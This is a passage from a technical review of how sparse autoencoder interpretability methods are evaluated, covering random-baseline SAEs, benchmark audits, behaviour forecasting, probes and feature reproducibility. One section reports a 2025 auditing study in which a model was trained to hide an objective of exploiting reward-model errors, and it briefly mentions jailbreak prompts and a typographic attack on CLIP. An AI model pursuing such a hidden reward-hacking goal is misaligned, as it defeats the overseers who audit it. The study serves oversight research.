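On real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted versions. A frozen decoder keeps every feature's direction at its random starting value. A frozen encoder keeps its random rows, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder directions. A soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move but keeps its cosine similarity to its starting value at or above 0.8.

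The comparison included three tests besides reconstruction. Automated interpretability measured how accurately a language model could use a feature's description to detect which texts activate it. Sparse probing measured how well the single best feature for a concept, such as a language or a sentiment, detects that concept. Causal editing copied selected feature strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. The editing score averaged success at changing the first fact and preserving the second.

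In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the best restricted versions came close to the fully trained SAE:

| Test | Best restricted version | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

No single version produced all three results. The soft-frozen decoder nearly matched the trained SAE on interpretability and slightly beat it on editing, but scored 0.66 on probing. The 0.69 probing score came from a frozen decoder that scored only 0.55 on editing. Its random directions followed the covariance of real activations, so they still contained some information about the model. The frozen encoder did worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

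The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees from its random start. Training can then make it the sum of 0.8 times that start and 0.6 times any perpendicular direction, which gives it a similarity of 0.6 to the perpendicular direction. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

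Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any soft-frozen feature being able to match a given true direction exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a feature can be useful without an exact match, and the encoder can learn freely. Results with stricter limits show how much the freedom to move matters:

| Minimum similarity to the random start | Possible similarity to a perpendicular direction | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
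|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that the probing and editing scores are stable between 0.80 and 0.95. In the last row, where directions cannot move at all, the editing score drops to 0.56. The probing score barely depends on the limit, probably because probing picks the best of 73,728 features, and even a random dictionary of that size offers many chances of a good match.

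Editing scores also need their own baseline. An edit that does nothing changes none of the facts it targets but preserves all the others, so it should score about 0.5. One frozen SAE for Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and did no better than chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The test could hardly have shown a large difference between good and bad SAEs for that model, because even the good ones scored only slightly higher than an edit that does nothing.

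### Whether SAEs learn nothing or the metrics cannot tell

The evidence suggests that SAEs learn more than random components provide. Across the two models, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than frozen versions in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each version had only three training runs, so these comparisons may have missed some real differences.

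TopK SAEs recovered equally common features in the artificial data almost perfectly, which shows that SAE training can find the right directions under favourable conditions. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on chess, where SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

The results are better read as showing that the metrics are poor at telling learned features from random ones. Korznikov and colleagues likewise call their findings a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs". This reading doesn't show that earlier claims about SAEs were right, however. If a paper's main evidence is an interpretability score of 0.90, and a partly random SAE scores 0.87, most of that score isn't evidence of learned directions. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new design train all three restricted versions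 with the same data and settings, and report the gap on each metric separately.

### An audit of the standard benchmarks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin audited SAEBench, the most widely used set of SAE tests. Part of the audit tested whether the benchmarks can detect a broken SAE. Chanin made two broken copies of a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B. The first had random weights, with a threshold that kept the usual number of features active. The second had its directions shuffled among the features, so each feature fired at the right time but contributed the wrong direction.

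| Benchmark | Original | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing, larger version | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The random SAE scored lower on every benchmark. But the first three use only the encoder, so shuffling the directions could not affect their scores, and an SAE with meaningless directions could still do well on them. Their baseline is also high. Guessing scores 0.5 on sparse probing, and the random SAE's score is about two thirds of the way from there to the original's.

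The random SAE's editing score of 0.291 is much lower than the scores Korznikov and colleagues found for frozen SAEs, but the methods differ. Chanin randomised both halves of a finished SAE, whereas Korznikov and colleagues froze one half and let the other adapt to it during training.

The last two benchmarks in the table passed this check but failed others. Spurious correlation removal takes a classifier that has learned a misleading association, such as one between profession and gender, and measures how much of the bias disappears after ablating the features most associated with gender. On artificial data, this benchmark ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation ablates the features that matter most to a classifier for one category and measures how much more this degrades that classifier than classifiers for other categories.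 When 50 or more features were ablated, its scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. Chanin recommends against using either benchmark.

Random variation in benchmark scores can also obscure a comparison with a null. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE. Targeted probe perturbation with 50 features averaged 0.094, but two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to reliably tell them apart. Chanin found that the most reliable benchmark was the larger version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of five. When the probe used a single feature, a difference of 0.004 was enough.

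Even a repeatable test may stop distinguishing good SAEs from better ones. In Chanin's artificial version of sparse probing, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 accuracy when the probe could use 16 features, even though the average similarity between the SAEs' directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

### Features that pass a null test

Rejecting every null feature does not establish what an accepted feature does. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) trained TopK SAEs on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. It linked each feature to the next token that was most over-represented when the feature fired, and accepted the link if that token was more than four times as common as usual. The 16 nulls included random directions, scrambled features and noisy copies of real ones. The test rejected all 16, but with so few nulls, the true acceptance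 rate for nulls like these could be as high as 17%.

The study then ablated the most strongly linked features on new text. A link counted as supported if ablation harmed predictions of the linked token significantly more than other predictions. This was true of 45% of the features, compared with 0.5% of controls with similar activity. The links therefore helped predict the features' effects, but more than half of the accepted features had no causal support. Support ranged from 24% in layer 4 of the smaller model to 58% in layer 16 of the larger one. The test may have missed some real effects, so 45% is not an estimate of how many links were correct.

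## Predicting behaviour on held-out cases

Researchers who already know how a model behaves can easily adjust an account until it fits. To prevent this, a held-out prediction test requires them to finalise the account and write down their predictions for cases that played no part in building it before they run the model on those cases. The predictions are about the model's behaviour, whereas those in similar tests of feature descriptions are about when a feature fires.

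### Freezing the account

In the invented account from earlier, twelve features produce the choice between "is" and "are". Freezing the account means fixing the list of features, their descriptions and the rule that turns them into a forecast. For each new sentence, a forecaster works out which features should be active, adds up their expected effects on each verb, and predicts the verb with the higher total. The forecaster can use practice sentences to set the probability. If the verb with the higher total was correct in 180 of 200 practice sentences with a similar gap between the totals, the forecaster gives the predicted verb a 90% probability.

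Researchers also have to state what the forecaster may look at. A forecaster who sees only the sentence has to rely entirely on the account. One who also sees the activations at a middle layer doesn't need to explain the computation before that layer. Anyone who sees the activations at the last layer can calculate the answer without an account. Similarly, the faithfulness scores that Marks and colleagues computed on held-out sentences are not forecasts, because they come from running the model's own components.

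Leakage occurs when information about the test cases gets into the account. This happens if researchers choose features using sentences that later appear in the test, or adjust the account after a disappointing result and rerun the same test. It can also happen when the test sentences share a template with the sentences used to develop the account, because a pattern specific to that template will look general.

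Held-out cases can contain the same shortcut as the training data. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) looked for features that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. One of the best appeared to respond to question marks, which separated the prompts because only the harmless dataset contained questions. A classifier that used this feature would have done well on held-out prompts from the same two datasets, but probably badly on other prompts. They removed this and other formatting differences before running their main tests.

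An account's predictions also need a baseline, and the most informative one is the predictions of a forecaster who has studied the same practice cases but has seen only their inputs and outputs. This forecaster might know that the model usually picks the right verb, or that it makes more mistakes when the nearer noun is plural. Anyone can learn these patterns without looking inside the model, so an account's predictions are evidence for what it says about the internals only if they are more accurate than the forecaster's.

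### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is a standard measure of probability forecasts. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose three forecasters predict whether a model will answer each of ten prompts correctly, and the model answers eight correctly. The first uses a mechanistic account of the model and gives a 90% chance of a correct answer for every prompt. The second knows only that the model answered 80% of the practice prompts correctly, and gives 80% for every prompt. The third has a better account, which helps to identify the two prompts that the model gets wrong.

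| Forecast | Eight correct answers | Two wrong answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every prompt | 8 × 0.01 = 0.08 | 2 × 0.81 = 1.62 | 0.17 |
| 80% on every prompt | 8 × 0.04 = 0.32 | 2 × 0.64 = 1.28 | 0.16 |
| 95% on the eight, 30% on the two | 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02 | 2 × 0.09 = 0.18 | 0.02 |

The first account gave no information beyond the base rate, even though its forecasts were right eight times out of ten. The third forecaster did far better by distinguishing between prompts.

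Ten prompts are too few to separate the first two forecasters. If the model had answered nine correctly, the scores would have been 0.09 and 0.10, and the first account would have scored better. A constant forecast of 90% scores better than one of 80% whenever the model is right more than 85% of the time. Even if the model's true accuracy were 90%, the test would need about 140 prompts for the expected difference in scores to exceed its 95% margin of error.

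Many studies report AUC instead, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC does not measure whether the probabilities are accurate. Forecasts of 51% for the eight correct answers and 50% for the two wrong ones would have a perfect AUC but a Brier score of 0.24, which is worse than the score from forecasting the base rate for every answer.

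### Four grades of new case

How much a successful forecast supports an account depends on how the new cases differ from the old ones. The "is" or "are" account could face four grades of test:

| Grade | Example | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs of the same kind | New sentences with the same structure, using nouns from the same list | The account fits only its original examples |
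| Shifted inputs | Questions, or sentences with spelling mistakes | The account relies on a surface pattern in the original sentences |
| New interventions | Switching off two features together after studying each one separately | The account misses how features interact |
| Behaviours nobody had looked for | An unexpected error, such as choosing "are" after a book title that contains a plural noun | The account summarises known behaviour without explaining it |

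An account can pass a later grade but fail an earlier one. For example, it might predict the effects of new interventions on familiar sentences but fail on questions.

### Classifying a prompt and forecasting a response

Much of the SAE work on prediction uses probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations. A probe usually predicts a label that people gave the input, which may not match what the model will do. In the DeepMind study, a harmful prompt was labelled "harmful" even if it got the model to comply.

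In a hypothetical test, people label 50 of 100 prompts as harmful, and the model refuses 45 of those and 5 of the other 50.

| Detector | Agreement with the labels | Agreement with refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that has learned the labels perfectly | 100% | 90% |
| Feature that tracks what the model treats as harmful | 90% | 100% |

A test against labels can favour a probe over an SAE feature even when the feature better predicts the model's behaviour. A commenter on the DeepMind results made this point and suggested predicting, after the model has read part of the prompt, whether it will refuse. Poor results for SAE probes are therefore only indirect evidence of how well an SAE account would predict behaviour.

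### Predicting when a model will be right

Huang, Tao and colleagues came closer to forecasting behaviour in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025). They tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers would be correct, which depends on what the model does as well as on the prompt. They used distributed alignment search, the supervised method described earlier, rather than SAEs to locate the variables of a proposed algorithm inside the model.

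In the task about Mary and John, one such variable is whether the answer is the first or the second name. To predict whether the model would answer a new prompt correctly, the researchers copied the activation for this variable from that prompt into several others that the model was known to answer correctly. If the copied activation represents "second name", the model should switch to the second name in those prompts too. The more reliably this happens, the more likely the model's answer to the new prompt is correct. The researchers call this method counterfactual simulation.

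They compared it with the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities of its output tokens, and with a probe trained to predict correctness from the activation at the last token of the prompt. Their shifted inputs changed things that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the wording or the currency symbol, but that did make the model less accurate. Rephrasing the sentences about names, for instance, lowered its accuracy from 98% to 71%. The table gives AUC for three of the five tasks, using the best version of the confidence score in each case:

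| Task and inputs | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, same kind | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Price within a range, same kind | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Price in another currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Multiple-choice exam, same kind | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| Exam with distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

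The price task shows why new inputs of the same kind are a weak test. The probe was the best of the three methods on such inputs, but it fell almost to chance when only the currency format changed. Counterfactual simulation also got worse, but much less. It did best on eight of the ten shifted test sets. One exception was an instruction-following task with longer prompts, where it scored 0.860 and the model's confidence scored 0.931.

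These results are good evidence that knowing part of a mechanism can help to predict failures on unfamiliar inputs, but they don't complete the forecasting test. In its simplest form, the method takes the model's actual answer and estimates whether it is right, so it doesn't forecast what the model will say. Huang and colleagues also built test sets in which half of the answers were wrong, whereas the model's actual accuracy in the new currency format was 91%. A constant forecast of 91% would have a Brier score of about 0.08 there, and we can't tell from AUC whether counterfactual simulation could beat that. The comparison also didn't include a baseline trained on the text of past prompts and whether the model had answered them correctly.

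### SAE probes on shifted inputs

Smith and colleagues expected SAE probes to perform well on shifted inputs, because a classifier that uses a few interpretable features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data than one that uses thousands of raw activation values.

They trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The shifted test set contained 3,850 prompts from different datasets. It included two jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's refusals) not in the training data, and new ways to make a harmful-looking request harmless, such as asking the model only to repeat the text in capitals.

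A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 on held-out prompts of the original kind and 0.999 on the shifted set. Probes that used a single SAE feature failed to fit even the training data. SAE probes that used about 20 features fitted the training data and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the shifted ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

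Part of the explanation is that SAEs discard relevant information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on an SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the probe's score fell by 0.002 on ordinary test prompts but by 0.048 on the shifted set, so testing only on ordinary prompts would have made the loss look negligible.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) covered many more tasks, with 113 datasets for Gemma-2-9B. Eight of these datasets also had shifted test sets, which changed the language of the text, replaced historical figures with cartoon characters or used unusually difficult examples. Ordinary logistic regression on the activations often generalised to these test sets better than an SAE probe did.

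One study tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard methods helped on inputs of the same kind as the training data. For each dataset, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data. They chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, but average test performance was slightly lower than with the standard methods alone.

Some of the SAE probes relied on irrelevant features. The probe for detecting the phrase "living room" used eight features, including one for mentions of living rooms and another described as covering materials for scientific experiments. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank the features by how relevant their descriptions were, then kept only the top one. This raised AUC on the shifted sentences by 0.024, and the same procedure raised it by 0.052 on a logical entailment task. In these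 two cases, the descriptions contained information missing from the training labels.

Not all of the evidence is against SAEs. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested whether SAE features that detect answerable questions in one dataset also work in four others. Residual-stream probes did better than SAE features within a dataset, but both gave mixed results on the other datasets. In a post about detecting personal data for Rakuten, Goodfire argues that earlier evaluations may have underestimated SAE probes because they mostly used clean labels and inputs with little distribution shift. That description fits most of the 113 datasets, but not the DeepMind study.

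Samuel Marks, who led the study of sparse feature circuits, objects that even a perfect SAE might not produce better sparse probes, because these experiments mainly test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. He thinks a fairer test would let people choose which features a classifier may use, based on their understanding of those features.

### Removing gender from a classifier

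Marks and colleagues had already run a test of that kind, called SHIFT. They trained classifiers to distinguish professors from nurses using short biographies, but every professor in the training set was male and every nurse was female, so a classifier could succeed by learning gender instead of profession. The test set contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

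The researchers found the feature circuit that each classifier used and inspected its features. For Pythia-70M, they judged 55 of the 67 features to be irrelevant to profession, many because they concerned gender, and set them to zero. Doing so amounts to predicting that the classifier will depend much less on gender without those features. They chose the features without using the balanced data or any other labels that separate gender from profession. They then retrained the last step of the classifier on the original, biased biographies.

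| Classifier | Pythia accuracy | Pythia, worst group | Gemma accuracy | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 18.0% |
| Chosen features removed | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Chosen features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

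The descriptions were evidently a good guide to what the features did. In Pythia, removing the features the researchers chose gave the same overall accuracy before retraining as removing the 55 features identified from the balanced data as most responsible for the bias. Removing random features had almost no effect.

However, a simple rule based on the input does about as well as removing SAE features. In *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* (2025), the author deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and trained a probe on what was left. It reached 93.7% accuracy on balanced data and 89.2% for the worst group, but it used an earlier layer than the original experiment. At the original layer, accuracy was 86.5%, compared with 61.9% for the biased classifier. Removing just ten SAE features, all from the SAE immediately after the embeddings,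 gave 85.6%, compared with 88.5% for removing all 55.

Marks accepted the criticism and said SHIFT might work here only because it is equivalent to deleting words. If so, it might fail on concepts that no short list of words captures. Marks also pointed out that SHIFT can expose an unwanted correlation that nobody has noticed, whereas someone who deletes gendered words must already know that gender is the problem. The experiment supports the descriptions of the features, but a task where deletion fails would be a much better test of whether an internal account adds anything.

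### Forecasting the effects of combined interventions

An account often describes features one at a time and assumes that their effects add up. Suppose a model's score is 2 if feature A, feature B or both are active, and 0 if neither is. When both are active, switching off either one alone changes nothing. If the effects added up, switching off both would also change nothing, but the score falls to 0.

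Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how often such interactions matter. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features and ran the model with 384 random combinations of them switched on or off. They left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the reconstruction error. They used 256 of the combinations to fit an additive model, in which each feature contributes a fixed amount, and a second model with an extra term for each pair of features. They then tested both fitted models on the other 128 combinations.

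Their main measure is the share of the variance in the model's response that the additive model leaves unexplained. In the example with A and B, the four possible scores are 0, 2, 2 and 2, and the best additive model predicts 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The mean squared error is 0.25 and the variance is 0.75, so the unexplained share is one third. Adding a term for the pair would reduce this share to zero.

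The main tests covered six behaviours in each of Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. Additive models usually worked well, with an average rank correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual responses. Adding pair terms raised it to 0.996. SAE features also combined more simply than arbitrary directions. When the researchers randomly rotated the 16 features' contributions within the same subspace, the additive model left more unexplained in all 18 settings. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral, the median unexplained share rose from 2% to 12%.

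The additive model did much worse at predicting the effects of steering. Ma and colleagues combined 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B and measured the overall response on 1,400 exam questions:

| Model of the combined effects | Variation left unexplained | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 64% | 0.587 |
| With pairs | 39% | 0.779 |

The average effects of individual steering directions were therefore poor predictors of their combined effect. The effects of removing already active features seem easier to predict than those of adding new ones, although the two experiments also differed in their tasks and measurements.

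These are real forecasts of new interventions, but they come from statistical models that were fitted to hundreds of other interventions on the same prompt or set of questions and do not use the features' descriptions. A mechanistic account would have to forecast the effects from far fewer measurements, preferably on new prompts. Fitting every pair soon becomes impractical, since 16 features form 120 pairs and 1,000 features form 499,500.

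Across six SAEs for the same layer of a smaller Gemma model, reconstruction error on a prompt was almost unrelated to how often the additive model predicted the wrong direction for an effect. The unexplained share correlated more strongly with these mistakes, at 0.27 to 0.43 on the three behaviours tested.

### Finding behaviours nobody had looked for

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether researchers could discover a language model's hidden objective. It trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams that knew nothing about the objective or the training then looked for worrying behaviour and its cause. Their methods included SAEs, analysis of the training data and attempts to make the model misbehave. Three teams found the objective.

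The game shows that auditors can find something important without knowing in advance what it is, but it provides less evidence about SAEs. The teams had other methods, and Marks, who worked on the game, later acknowledged that semantic search, which finds text by meaning, was a good alternative. Marks concluded that understanding the training data without interpretability tools was easier than expected.

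Anthropic's researchers confirmed that the model with the hidden objective also adopted other behaviours that it believed reward models would favour, including some that its training had never reinforced. An auditor could have forecast these behaviours from the objective, but not from a list of the model's known bad habits. A stricter version of the game could require auditors to make such forecasts, with probabilities, before they test the model. It could also include models with no hidden objective, to measure false alarms. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a similar model and its datasets with *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so other researchers can now try their own methods.

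An older example concerns CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. In 2021 OpenAI described a CLIP neuron that responds both to pictures of piggy banks and to the string "$$$". This suggests that adding dollar signs to a photograph of something else might make the model classify it as a piggy bank. OpenAI tried this with a picture of a dog, and CLIP labelled it a piggy bank. Researchers call this technique a typographic attack.

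According to the contribution notes in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), Alec Radford was the first to observe that CLIP was learning to read, and he proposed the attacks after the discovery that the model used text to classify images. That discovery may have been enough to suggest the attacks without any study of individual neurons, so it is unclear whether they count as a new behaviour predicted from a neuron. The finance neuron still helps to explain why this string works.

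### Good forecasts and true mechanisms

An account can predict a model's behaviour well without identifying the mechanism behind it. Huang and colleagues tested this by training a probe on the part of the activation that remained after they removed the variable they had located. On the task about names, the probe predicted whether the model would be correct with an AUC of 0.737. When the names came from another language, the AUC fell to 0.541, close to chance, which showed that the probe had relied on a correlation that had little to do with the mechanism.

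They don't always do so. On a factual recall task, the same kind of probe scored 0.859 on familiar inputs and 0.812 and 0.837 on two shifted sets. Researchers only partly understand the mechanism for this task, so the remaining activation may contain other causes of the answer. It may also contain a correlate that holds under both shifts, such as how familiar a subject is. Forecasts alone can't distinguish these explanations, but interventions on the remaining activation could help.

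A true account can also predict badly, because small errors at each step compound, as they did for the 20 neuron descriptions earlier. These errors cause more wrong predictions when the model's decision is close. Suppose the account's error in predicting the difference between two logits is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It will predict the wrong answer in about 0.1% of cases where the true difference is 3, but in 31% of cases where the difference is 0.5. Two tests of the same account could therefore give very different results just because one contains more close decisions.

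A prediction that removing a feature will change the model's answer can fail because backup pathways produce the same answer. Such a failure is evidence that the account is incomplete, but not that the feature plays no role.

A variable's location also affects how well it predicts behaviour. Huang and colleagues found that swapping representations in some early layers had strong, predictable effects, but those representations were weak predictors of whether the model would answer correctly. They suggest that the model gets these easy early steps right even when it later makes a mistake.

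Predicting intermediate steps can help locate such failures. If the account of how the model chooses between "is" and "are" correctly predicts whether the model represents the subject as plural in 99% of new sentences, but predicts the verb in only 67%, most of the error must arise after the model has identified the subject. Researchers can then look there for a pathway missing from the account, and test the revised account on sentences they have not yet used.

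## Whether repeated analyses give the same account

An account can predict a model's behaviour well even if some of its content reflects chance or its author's preferences. To check for this, researchers can repeat the analysis after retraining the SAE on other data or with another random seed (the number that sets its starting weights), or after changing the dictionary size or the method. They can also work out what other competent analysts would have concluded from the same model. Agreement in one of these comparisons doesn't guarantee agreement in the others.

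### Matching features between dictionaries

The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so researchers match features between SAEs by direction. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and count two features as the same if their similarity reaches a threshold. A common threshold is 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees.

Suppose one SAE has three features in a plane, at 0, 90 and 200 degrees, and another has features at 20, 130 and 260 degrees.

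| First SAE | Closest in second SAE | Similarity | Match at 0.9 | Match at 0.7 | Match at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 20° | 0.94 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 90° | 130° | 0.77 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 200° | 260° | 0.50 | No | No | Yes |

The SAEs share one, two or all three of their features, depending on the threshold. Even the lowest threshold would be far above chance in a real model. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given feature would typically have a similarity of about 0.14. But two features with a similarity of 0.4 could still behave quite differently, because only 16% of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

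### Seeds and training data

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They paired the features one to one and counted a pair as shared only if the encoder rows and the decoder directions each had a similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their 32,768 features. Two for Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their roughly 131,000 features. Among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

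Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on detection. Its counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappears in another run. The average was about 75%, higher than in the Pythia study, but they used a smaller dictionary and compared only decoder directions. About 52% of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). About 8% were still unstable after training on 10 billion tokens.

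Removing the unstable features harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features also fired less often, and many seemed to respond to fragments of words. Their instability is therefore less worrying for an account of average behaviour than for a search for rare dangers. If a feature appears in 5% of runs, a researcher needs 45 runs for a 90% chance of finding it at least once. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled several runs and kept the features that reappeared most often. This produced a more reproducible dictionary with no apparent loss of explained variance, but an auditor might be looking for the features it leaves out.

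Measuring stability detects problems that description scores can miss. When the same team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although many descriptions still scored well. But stable features aren't necessarily correct, since SAEs with decoders frozen at the same random values would match perfectly.

### Reproducible subspaces

Two SAEs can have no matching features and still span the same subspace of activation space. Suppose one has the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but the highest cosine similarity between them is 0.67, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7.

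Gerasimov and colleagues think much of the instability has this cause. They built artificial data in 32 dimensions with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. The ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs still recovered the plane itself much better than chance.

In GPT-2, the unstable features had an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable ones. That is still much of the space, and a random 450-dimensional subspace would contain 59% of a typical vector's squared length. The leading directions among one run's unstable features also accurately fitted the unstable features of other runs, which is more informative than the dimension alone. Shared subspaces are therefore a good explanation for some of the instability, but the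 result doesn't show that they account for every unstable feature.

### Good scores without the same features

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with references trained on 500 million. Reconstruction often came close to the reference with far less data, and interpretability scores were sometimes better with less. Agreement on individual features took much longer. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B:

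| SAE design | Tokens | Encoder and decoder pick the same counterpart | Both similarities also above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |

Having a counterpart can mean very little. One feature for medical words had a counterpart that fired on mathematical expressions and code.

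These figures need to be compared with a ceiling, the agreement between two full runs with different seeds, which may itself be well below 100%. The test may also have been lenient. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the feature has the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights. Different starting weights would probably have lowered the agreement further.

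### Dictionary size and the search for canonical units

More data or better training might eventually make SAEs of one size agree, but researchers would still have to choose the size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature divides into simpler ones). They tested for these properties in GPT-2 SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features.

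One study tested completeness by inserting features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the inserted feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacks. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no match in an SAE half the size at a similarity threshold of 0.7, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding the unmatched features cut the smaller SAE's reconstruction error by almost 10%. For two SAEs of the same size, 94% of features matched, a much higher share than Paulo and Belrose found. They attribute the difference to their larger dictionaries and use of the TopK design.

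Larger SAEs fill gaps but also merge concepts. With three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can use six features and activate two for a blue square, while a larger one can use nine, one per combination, and activate only one. Sparsity favours the nine-feature version because fewer features activate, which is also why it favours absorption. Leask and colleagues looked for merged features by training a second SAE on the directions of the first SAE's features. It split an "Einstein" feature into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the decomposition is far from exact, but it is good evidence that many features in large SAEs aren't atomic.

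These results also depend on the threshold. Leask and colleagues chose 0.7 for GPT-2 because features below it tended to improve the smaller SAE, and they chose 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B by the same reasoning.

The choice of SAE design involves another trade-off, between feature stability and explained variance. In GPT-2 experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, only 0.3% of a ReLU SAE's features were unstable, compared with 9.8% for a TopK SAE of similar sparsity, but the ReLU SAE explained 83% of the variance and the TopK SAE explained 89%.

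### Many explanations of one small network

Circuits can also differ between analyses, and in a tiny network researchers can count the alternatives. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks whether only the first input is true or only the second is true.

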